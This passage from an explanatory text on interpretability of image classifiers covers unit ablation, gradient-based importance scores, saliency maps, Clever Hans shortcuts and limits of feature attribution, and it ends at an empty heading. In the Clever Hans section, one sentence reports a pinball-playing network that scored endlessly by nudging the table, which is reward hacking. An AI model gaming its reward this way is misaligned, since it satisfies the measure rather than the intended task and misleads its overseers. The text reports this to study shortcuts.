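where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

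A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it would do. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, where removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on partly random labels lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. Memorising those labels appears to make a network depend on more of its units.

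Average performance can hide what a unit does, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognises 365 kinds of places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but made the network much worse at recognising places with beds.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this for every class in a similar network. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed different sets of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer. The middle column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places, where guessing scores 50%:

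| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So losing a few units can make a network almost useless for one class without noticeably changing its overall accuracy. To find such damage, an investigator has to check each class separately.

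### Predicting the damage

Removing every unit in turn is slow in a large network, so researchers often estimate the damage from gradients. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, approximate the loss by a straight line. If a unit has activation a, the loss without it is

L(0) ≈ L(a) − a × ∂L/∂a

The estimated change is therefore |a × ∂L/∂a|, known as the Taylor score. SNIP uses the same kind of product for single weights.

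Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, compared this score with actual lesions in a very small network that classifies handwritten digits with about 95.5% accuracy. The network has five hidden layers, three of which contain only five neurons each. The researchers trained it ten times from different starting weights. In each trained copy, they set each of the 15 neurons in those three layers to zero in turn and recorded the drop in accuracy, for 150 lesions.

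They also computed a measure from information theory that they call vulnerability. It is the share of the layer's information about the digit that would disappear with neuron i:

vᵢ = [H(Y | all neurons except i) − H(Y | all neurons)] / I

H is the remaining uncertainty about the digit Y, and I is the information the whole layer carries about Y. Suppose the layer carries 3 bits and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty. If the uncertainty rises to 0.9 bits without neuron i, neuron i's vulnerability is (0.9 − 0.3)/3 = 0.2. If another neuron is an exact copy of neuron i, the uncertainty doesn't rise, and the vulnerability is 0.

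These are the rank correlations between each score and the damage within the three small layers:

| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Taylor score | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Variation in activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

Only vulnerability predicted the damage reliably in all three layers. In a further experiment that supports this link, Gutknecht and colleagues trained new networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron in a small layer at each pass. This cut the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold without lowering the network's accuracy. Removing a neuron from that layer then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the ordinary networks.

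The comparison may be unfair to the Taylor score, because the researchers computed every score on the training images. The network classified 99.89% of these correctly, so most of their gradients were probably tiny. Levin and colleagues avoided this problem by using new images.

Vulnerability is also hard to use in larger networks. Gutknecht and colleagues rounded each activation to one of eight levels, so five neurons have 8⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. With hundreds of neurons, almost every training image has its own pattern, and the remaining neurons still identify the image when one neuron is missing. Vulnerability is then close to zero for every neuron, regardless of how much harm a lesion would do. In a larger network the same researchers trained to reconstruct photographs of faces, layers with up to 2,048 activations had a vulnerability of about zero.

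The Taylor score has done much better in large image classifiers. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) removed single filters from three networks trained on ImageNet. Within layers, the average rank correlation between a version of the score and the actual change in loss was 0.87 for ResNet-101, 0.97 for a VGG network and 0.85 for DenseNet-201. One likely reason is that removing one filter among hundreds has a small effect, which a straight line can approximate well, while removing one of five neurons has a large effect. The two studies also measured damage differently, since Gutknecht and colleagues used accuracy instead of loss.

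Where one computes the score matters too. In one set of layers in a ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when Molchanov and colleagues computed the score before batch normalisation instead of after it. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output, so weakening the output slightly before this step has almost no effect, but removing it altogether does.

### Why estimates and lesions disagree

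The Taylor score can be wrong in both directions. In these three examples, a class score depends on a single activation a, and the estimate is a times the gradient:

| Class score | a | Estimated drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The smaller of a and 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 × ReLU(a − 1.9) | 2 | 20 | 1 |

The second example is a case of saturation, so the estimate misses the unit completely. In the third, the score is steep near a = 2 but flat below 1.9, so the estimate is 20 times too high. Ablation-CAM avoids this problem by setting each feature map to zero and measuring the drop in the class score. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that the method weights each map by this drop instead of the gradient, which requires running the network again for every map.

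Even an exact measurement of the effect of removing one unit can mislead if other units do the same job, just as occlusion can miss a wheel when a headlight alone is enough to identify a car. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which removing selective units one at a time suggested they were unhelpful, but removing them in groups suggested they were beneficial. For pruning, *OrthoReg* (2020) notes that filters within a layer are often highly correlated, so their individual scores do not add up to the importance of the group. The method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) works like LIME, but removes random sets of network components rather than parts of the image.

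Other units may also contain the missing information without the network using it. Gutknecht and colleagues show that the rise in loss after a lesion has two parts, one caused by lost information and the other by the later layers failing to use what remains. Vulnerability measures only the first part. A neuron with a vulnerability of zero can still cause errors when it fails, because the later weights depend on its signal. Retraining those weights could repair this damage, but it could not restore information that no other neuron carries.

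The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average value did significantly more damage than setting it to zero in their network for small photographs. *FlyHack* (2026) removed every connection in turn from models of a fly's visual system and compared the effects with gradient-based estimates. The estimated effect sizes were more accurate when they assumed the same replacement value as the actual removal. Even then, of the connections whose removal had the largest effects, Integrated Gradients ranked 127 nowhere near the top, and a Taylor-style score did the same with 72. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory, meaning that they normally suppress activity.

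## Networks that learned the wrong thing

Levin and colleagues could trace errors to particular filters because they knew which answers were wrong. But a network that has learned a shortcut often gives the right answer, and it can be very accurate on pictures from the same source as its training pictures.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for everyday objects. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For the deep network, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for "horse" highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, some maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth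 of the horse pictures have a tag naming the source of the photograph.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The maps had only suggested that the tag mattered, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Researchers call this reliance on an incidental cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

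Nobody can look through thousands of maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps, so a person only has to look at a few from each group. The older classifier's horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

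The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. SpRAy should therefore work well for a cue that stays in one place, but it may miss one that moves. Someone also has to judge what each group means. A source tag has nothing to do with horses, but a hurdle could be useful context or a shortcut, depending on where people plan to use the classifier.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

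Training can also reward the wrong behaviour without misleading pictures. Another network in the study learned to play a pinball video game, and its maps gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. It had learned to score endlessly by keeping the ball rolling over the same switch, nudging the table in a way that would have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

### Shortcuts learned without class labels

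Developers often build a classifier on top of a network that has already learned to represent images from a large collection without class labels. Any classifier built this way may inherit the network's shortcuts.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. They combined X-rays from a large American archive, none of which showed COVID-19, with a smaller collection from GitHub that contained both positive and negative cases. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from the archive but wrongly labelled 40% of the 25 negative images from GitHub as COVID-19.

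An ordinary saliency map explains a class score, but PubMedCLIP has no classes. It converts each image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the similarity of two images is

similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

Kauffmann and colleagues explained this similarity with a method called BiLRP. It computes an LRP map for each number in the list, for both images, and combines them:

B(i, j) = Σₖ Rₖ(i) × R′ₖ(j)

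where Rₖ(i) is the relevance of region i in the first image and R′ₖ(j) is the relevance of region j in the second. A high B means that the two regions together make the images similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the highest values came from written annotations on both images. The false-alarm rates had exposed the problem only because the researchers knew which collection each X-ray came from, whereas BiLRP did not need that information.

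They found similar faults in three general-purpose networks. CLIP, which also learned from images and captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. In pictures of fish, all three focused on people and largely ignored the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on each network, first on ordinary test pictures and then on pictures where the cue no longer helped:

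| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise that two altered crops come from the same photograph, and they can often do this using only a person in the middle. To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Its accuracy on the trucks with logos rose to 85.0%, which is good evidence that those feature maps had caused the drop.

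### Four planted faults

Researchers discovered these shortcuts in existing systems. Planting a fault tests saliency maps more strictly, because the researchers know in advance what a map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 saliency methods using four kinds of planted fault.

Adebayo and colleagues created a shortcut by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as if the matching animal were there. They used SSIM to compare each method's maps with two templates that left out the animal. The first template was bright across the whole background, and the second used the same method's map of an empty background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second template, and the researchers conclude that the maps identify this shortcut.

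The scores on the first template are less consistent. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08 despite having the highest scores on the second template. One variant squares the averaged gradients and the other shows how much they vary, so both probably leave most pixels close to zero. Two nearly empty maps can have a high SSIM even if their few bright pixels lie in different places. The baseline, random noise, is also easy to beat. A network that really recognised birds and dogs would have been a better baseline, since its maps might also cover some of the background.

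The second fault was the flipped labels described earlier. The researchers compared maps of the same training picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and one with the wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign that a label was wrong.

This may be because the network did not learn many of the wrong labels. A tenth of the training labels were wrong, and the network reproduced only about 93% of all the training labels, so it could have missed more than half of the wrong ones. Its answers for those pictures would not have changed, so its maps should not have changed either. Even where it did learn to label a bird "dog", it might have recognised the picture by the same bird-shaped region.

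A method that ranks training pictures may suit this fault better. It estimates how much each picture's presence in the training set affects the network's error on that same picture. A wrongly labelled picture tends to rank high because few others support its label. In a small test with 50 examples, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a wrong label, compared with about 50% when searching in random order. They caution that the method needs more testing.

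For the third fault, random weights in place of learned ones, the results matched those of the randomisation test.

The fourth fault was a mismatch between the pictures and the network. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its maps with those of a network trained on clothing. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was 0.70 but the rank correlation was 0.001. The maps looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, perhaps because both were mostly empty around the clothing. Someone could use the rank correlation to detect the mismatch only if they also had a network trained on clothing.

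The 54 people in the study described earlier rated how likely they were to recommend each network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were some of the median ratings:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants mostly judged the network trained on wrong labels by its predictions. But they knew what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

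### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can check the map of an X-ray that has one, but the dangerous shortcuts are often those that nobody has thought of. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps reveal such shortcuts, using networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. In each task, they linked one class to a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

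To make sure that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the network had not assigned to the linked class, and measured

shortcut score = share of these pictures that switch to the linked class

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. They then compared maps using SSIM. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

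| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged X-ray, with a template marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged X-ray, with the same template | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

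The first row suggests that the maps highlight a tag the network relies on. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so the maps may also highlight a tag that the network ignores. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of the normal network matched the template better than those of the shortcut network (0.76 against 0.71). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are prone to false alarms. It is uncertain how large this problem is, because the template is empty except for the tag, so a map that is dark almost everywhere can score well without highlighting the tag.

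The third row represents an investigator who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary X-rays. If the two networks' maps were identical, the investigator could not notice the fault. For guided backpropagation, they were very similar. The lower values for the other methods might be signs of the shortcut, but Arun and colleagues found that two normal networks trained separately can also have very different maps. Comparing two normal networks would show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. In practice, an investigator has only the suspect network, so there is no normal map to compare with.

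The researchers also asked 200 people to rate networks, about half of whom had trained one before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that had influenced a prediction most, and a control group saw only the predictions. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how a class score changes when the activations move towards those typical of a concept, such as a hospital tag. The investigator has to choose the concept and supply example pictures of it. These were the median ratings:

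| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw the maps trusted the shortcut network less than people who saw only its predictions, but they did not reject it, even after a warning. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. For this to work, the image must contain the cue, and the map must be for the class linked to that cue.

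### Cues without a place in the picture

All four saliency methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A map can outline an object such as a tag, but blur is a property of a large area. If a map highlights a blurred background, the viewer cannot tell whether the network used the blur, the colours or the objects in it.

Kauffmann and colleagues made such a cue visible in a simple system for detecting manufacturing defects. The system measures how much a photograph of a product differs, pixel by pixel, from photographs of flawless products. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. The maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, but they also spread part of the attribution over the background.

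To find out why, the researchers added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The step leaves the output unchanged, but it let the researchers attribute that output to frequencies as well as to pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from high frequencies.

This suggested that the system would fail without the fine detail. When the researchers switched to better resizing software, which smooths the picture, the system missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring every picture before analysis removed the dependence on fine detail and raised the F1 score with the new software from 0.80 to 0.93. A map over frequencies might also reveal the blurred-background shortcut, since blurring removes high frequencies, but Adebayo and colleagues tested only maps over pixels.

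### A marker that is no longer there

Maps of ordinary pictures were of little help in the tests with the hospital tag, but an experiment in Birchfield's textbook suggests that they can sometimes reveal a shortcut. He trained a small network to distinguish cats from automobiles, using 300 pictures of each. He trained a second network on the same pictures, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every automobile picture. The second network scored 98.0% on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it, while the first scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively.

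Relying on the marker alone, the second network would have labelled every clean picture "cat" and scored about 50%, so it must also have learned something about the objects. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the marker's exact position:

| Network | Test pictures | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
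| Trained with marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

Both methods found the marker when it was present. On clean pictures, the Grad-CAM peak still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, far more often than chance would predict for a corner that covers about 2.4% of the picture. The original network's peaks never fell there, even when the corner contained a marker, so the maps don't generally favour that corner.

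A saliency map that highlights an empty corner of a cat picture may describe the network correctly, even though it draws attention to a patch of background. The network has learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile", so an empty corner is evidence for "cat". Painting a square there could change the answer, and the large gradient in the corner correctly reflects this.

Birchfield considers Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector because it averages away noise in the gradients. He may be right, but his test records only the peak's location, not its height. Suppose a Grad-CAM map has values of 10 in the corner and 0.5 elsewhere when the marker is present, but 0.6 and 0.5 when it is absent. The peak would still be in the corner and would look just as bright after rescaling, although almost all the evidence had gone. The raw values would show whether this happened.

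Averaging the maps of many ordinary pictures might expose a shortcut that nobody suspects, provided that the cue always appears in the same place. A bright empty corner in one map could easily pass for a glitch, but if the same corner is bright in hundreds of maps, something about the network must be causing it. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues does not rule this out, since it did not include Grad-CAM. But Birchfield's result comes from one pair of small networks, in a textbook written largely by an AI model, and he knew which corner to check.

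### When using a marker is not a mistake

Even if a network really depends on a marker, the marker may not be a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that popular attribution methods also highlight suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection with the correct answer but help the network remove a disturbance from other parts of the input.

Suppose that a disease makes part of the lung brighter by 1, and that the exposure of the X-ray adds a random amount e to every pixel. A metal marker in the corner then has a brightness of e, whether or not the patient is ill. The network can compute

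lung − marker = (disease + e) − e = disease

The model correctly gives the marker a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the lung's weight. The plain gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP can all highlight such a marker.

To tell whether the network learned a shortcut, one has to check the training data. Covering the marker is not enough, because the output would change either way. A marker that is equally bright on X-rays of healthy and ill patients cannot predict the disease by itself, but if it appears mainly on those of ill patients, the network may have learned a shortcut.

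### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some questions about a model are beyond a whole family of attribution methods. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, introduced earlier, means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

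Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about whether their attributions can show how the output responds when a feature changes within a limited range around its current value, such as whether the score would rise or fall if a certain pixel became a little brighter.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. It also assumes that the possible models can behave one way inside the range and another way outside it, as neural networks easily can.

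An example with one feature shows why the attribution fails. The feature has a value of 2, the baseline is 0, and the range of interest is from 1.5 to 2.5:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x up to 1, then constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x/2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

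Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every case, because each model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the feature's current value. But a small increase in the feature doesn't change the first model's output, raises the second's and lowers the third's. By linearity, the same construction works for one feature among many.

Now suppose that someone uses a rule that looks at the attribution and answers "rising" with probability p. The rule cannot distinguish the second model from the third, so it answers "rising" with the same probability for both. It is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. For the worst pair of models, therefore,

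sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising a rising model and specificity is the chance of recognising that a model is not rising. Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution also gives a total of 1.

The same argument applies to shortcuts. The first model has an attribution of 1, although small changes in the feature have no effect. A model that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at x = 2 has an attribution of 0 there, although every small change around 2 affects its output. The brightness of a marker in the map therefore does not prove whether the network would respond to a slight change in that marker.

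The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that every map of a trained network is uninformative. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, used LRP maps to find a real shortcut. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have seen many failures of such methods in practice. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately make maps misleading while barely changing the prediction.

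Other questions have reliable answers. In the example, the attribution correctly gives the total effect of moving the feature from the baseline to 2. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. By definition, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small enough changes, and its values of 0, 0.5 and −1 distinguish the three models in the table. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so an attribution also describes what happens near the current value.

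The most general alternative is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that this can work better than many complex attribution methods once the question is precise. It can take many runs when the question involves several pixels at once. Someone who already suspects a particular marker needs far fewer, because they can add the marker to a few hundred pictures and count how many answers change.

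## Unfamiliar inputs and individual wrong answers

A network with no fault in its weights or training can still fail when an image is distorted, unfamiliar or difficult. A saliency map can help a user decide whether to believe an answer only if maps of wrong answers differ from maps of right answers to similar images. Several studies of unusual images did not make that comparison.

### Distorted and unfamiliar pictures

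Idowu and Almasoud (2023), in *Uncertainty in AI*, gave ResNet-50 five unusual pictures, four from the image generator DALL-E and one photograph of a cat. The network classified four correctly and misclassified a snail in a graduation cap as a rhinoceros beetle. They then rotated three of the pictures and applied a filter to the other two, and the network misclassified all five. Before the filter, the SmoothGrad map of the cat covered the whole animal. After the filter, when the network classified the cat as a bucket, the map covered only part of the body. When the network classified a chainsaw as a padlock, the map emphasised the engine and left out the saw.

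The network misclassified every altered picture, so the maps may have changed because the answers were wrong or just because the pictures were different. The filter might have shifted the cat's map even if the network had still answered "tabby cat". A better test would apply one kind of distortion to many pictures and compare the maps for pictures the network still recognises with the maps for those it doesn't.

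Mandal and colleagues had suitable photographs for such a test. They added noise to photographs of diseased leaves in five steps, and at the third step their network still classified 67% correctly. Brightening the photographs did the most harm overall, lowering accuracy from 99.6% to 24% at the strongest setting. But they recorded only accuracy for the distorted photographs and did not compute maps for them.

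Adversarial images are a special case, because someone has calculated the distortion to cause an error. The attacker looks for a change ε to the image x that solves

minimise p(correct class | x + ε), with the size of ε below a fixed limit

The limit can apply to the number of altered pixels or to the largest change in any pixel. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared one attack of each kind on a ResNet that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attacks had different effects on the Grad-CAM maps:

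| Attack | Map for the wrong class the network chose | Map for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a few pixels strongly | Moves towards or away from the altered pixels | Changes little |
| Changes every pixel slightly | Stays close to where the correct class's map was before the attack | Changes strongly |

Users normally see the map for the class the network chose. After the second attack in the table, that map highlights the same region as it would for a correct answer, so users cannot tell from it that the answer is wrong. The map for the correct class does change, but a user would have to know the correct class to ask for it. Such a change also does not always occur. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" stayed in place when Selvaraju and colleagues made their network answer "airliner". Kotyan and Vargas based their conclusions on example pictures and did not count how often each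 pattern occurred.

Maps of strange pictures may be more useful for studying a network's general habits. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, adults chose the shape about 96% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 34% of the time. The researchers trained another copy on pictures that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear, roughly as a baby's vision develops. It chose the shape 83% of the time, but was about four percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

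Grad-CAM maps were consistent with these results. They showed the ordinary network relying on small patches or scattered parts of the background, and the retrained one on patches spread over the object's shape. This agreement is encouraging because Lu and colleagues had measured the preference for shape without using the maps. However, it concerns a difference between two networks over many pictures, so a user cannot tell from it which individual answers are wrong.

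### The right object and the wrong answer

Mandal and colleagues' plant network made only nine errors on undistorted pictures. For five of them, the researchers drew one Grad-CAM map for the correct label and one for the label the network chose. In all five cases, both maps highlighted the same leaf.

Seven of the nine errors were false reports of flea beetle damage, four of them on healthy radish leaves. The beetles leave holes about a millimetre wide, which look much like accidental damage at the network's resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the right part of the image but could not distinguish the two conditions, so they recommend sharper pictures of the affected area.

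Their explanation is plausible, but the maps give it only weak support. The leaf fills most of each picture and the background is uniform, so a map has little else to highlight. Comparing the maps with the individual holes would be a stricter test. The network's confidence would not have revealed most of these errors either. The network gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.89, and more than 0.99 in four cases.

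### Explaining an error twice

Drawing a map for the wrong class and another for the right one shows both what supported the error and what the network could have used to recognise the right class. For the shark that ResNet-50 called a killer whale, the first map might highlight the nearby seal and boat, and the second the shark's body.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, explained 2,000 errors in both ways for each of three photograph classifiers. Their method divides a picture into 50 regions and ranks them by how much they matter for a chosen class. It gives a set X of regions the score

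score(X) = p(class | only X visible) + 1 − p(class | everything except X visible)

The score is high if the regions alone are enough to support the class and removing them eliminates that support. Suppose the probability of "shark" is 0.7 when only the regions are visible and 0.1 when they are removed. The score is then 0.7 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.

The simplest way to build the ranking is a greedy search, which tries every remaining region at each step and adds the best one. PhaseWin also starts by trying every region, then sets the weak ones aside and rechecks only a small group of strong candidates before its next full scan. For the misclassified pictures, this reduced the average number of network runs from about 1,750 to about 1,000.

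Gu and colleagues judged the rankings with the insertion test, where a larger area is better. They compared PhaseWin with the greedy search, the plain gradient and RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture thousands of times. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP:

| Network | Class explained | Plain gradient | RISE | PhaseWin | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | Wrong class chosen | 0.261 | 0.413 | 0.642 | 0.684 |
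| CLIP, transformer | Right class missed | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, convolutional | Wrong class chosen | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.426 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, convolutional | Right class missed | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.219 | 0.275 |
| ResNet-101 | Wrong class chosen | 0.275 | 0.373 | 0.631 | 0.667 |
| ResNet-101 | Right class missed | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.387 | 0.436 |

Every method scored lower for the missed class, as expected, because the network gives that class a lower probability. Searching had its greatest advantage for the missed class. For the CLIP transformer, PhaseWin's area was about 1.6 times RISE's for the chosen class and more than twice RISE's for the missed class.

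When PhaseWin revealed up to half of each picture, the CLIP transformer's probability for the missed class reached 0.646 on average. This suggests that many pictures contained enough evidence for the right answer, but something else in the picture outweighed it. However, a search over so many combinations of regions might raise the probability of almost any class, especially since partly covered pictures are unlike those the network trained on. Running the same search for an unrelated third class would show how much of the 0.646 reflects real evidence.

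PhaseWin's insertion area was also larger for correct answers than for the wrong classes the network chose, 0.799 against 0.642 for the CLIP transformer. The area depends on the network's confidence, so this difference doesn't show that the maps help detect errors better than confidence alone. Testing that would require comparing right and wrong answers given with the same confidence.

Explaining the missed class also requires knowing the correct label, so the method suits known errors. Without the label, a user could still compare the maps of the two highest-scoring classes. The image may be ambiguous if the maps highlight different objects, but if they highlight the same object, as with the leaves, the network may have trouble distinguishing the two classes.

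### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether maps can identify wrong answers. They ran their convolutional network and their transformer on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and the two hospitals in Hanoi. The study covers 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, but the Stanford labels include only eight. Each combination of an X-ray and a finding is one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

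A network flags a finding if its probability p is above a threshold t, which the researchers chose using data from the training hospital. The margin is

m = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.35 gives a margin of 0.23 and a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25. Both probabilities produce a flag, but the second is a more confident prediction.

Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital. The thresholds also worked badly at the new hospitals. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the convolutional network flagged 42% of cases at the training hospital but less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with edema higher than a random one without, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

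Before the analysis, the researchers specified three hypotheses about how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated at a new hospital than at the training hospital.
2. Maps of false alarms are less concentrated than maps of correct flags.
3. Adding this concentration to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

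#### Did the maps change?

The convolutional network's maps were less concentrated for most findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi, and they were not clearly more concentrated for any finding. The average over all flags did not show this because the hospitals had different mixtures of findings. In Hanoi, the transformer's maps were less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two.

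A hospital could therefore use such changes to notice that its X-rays differ from the training set, but not to conclude that the network has become less accurate. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's average AUROC for detecting findings was higher than at the training hospital (0.893 against 0.829), even though some of its maps were less concentrated. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to better labels, since panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi X-rays, while software extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports.

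#### Did the maps separate right from wrong?

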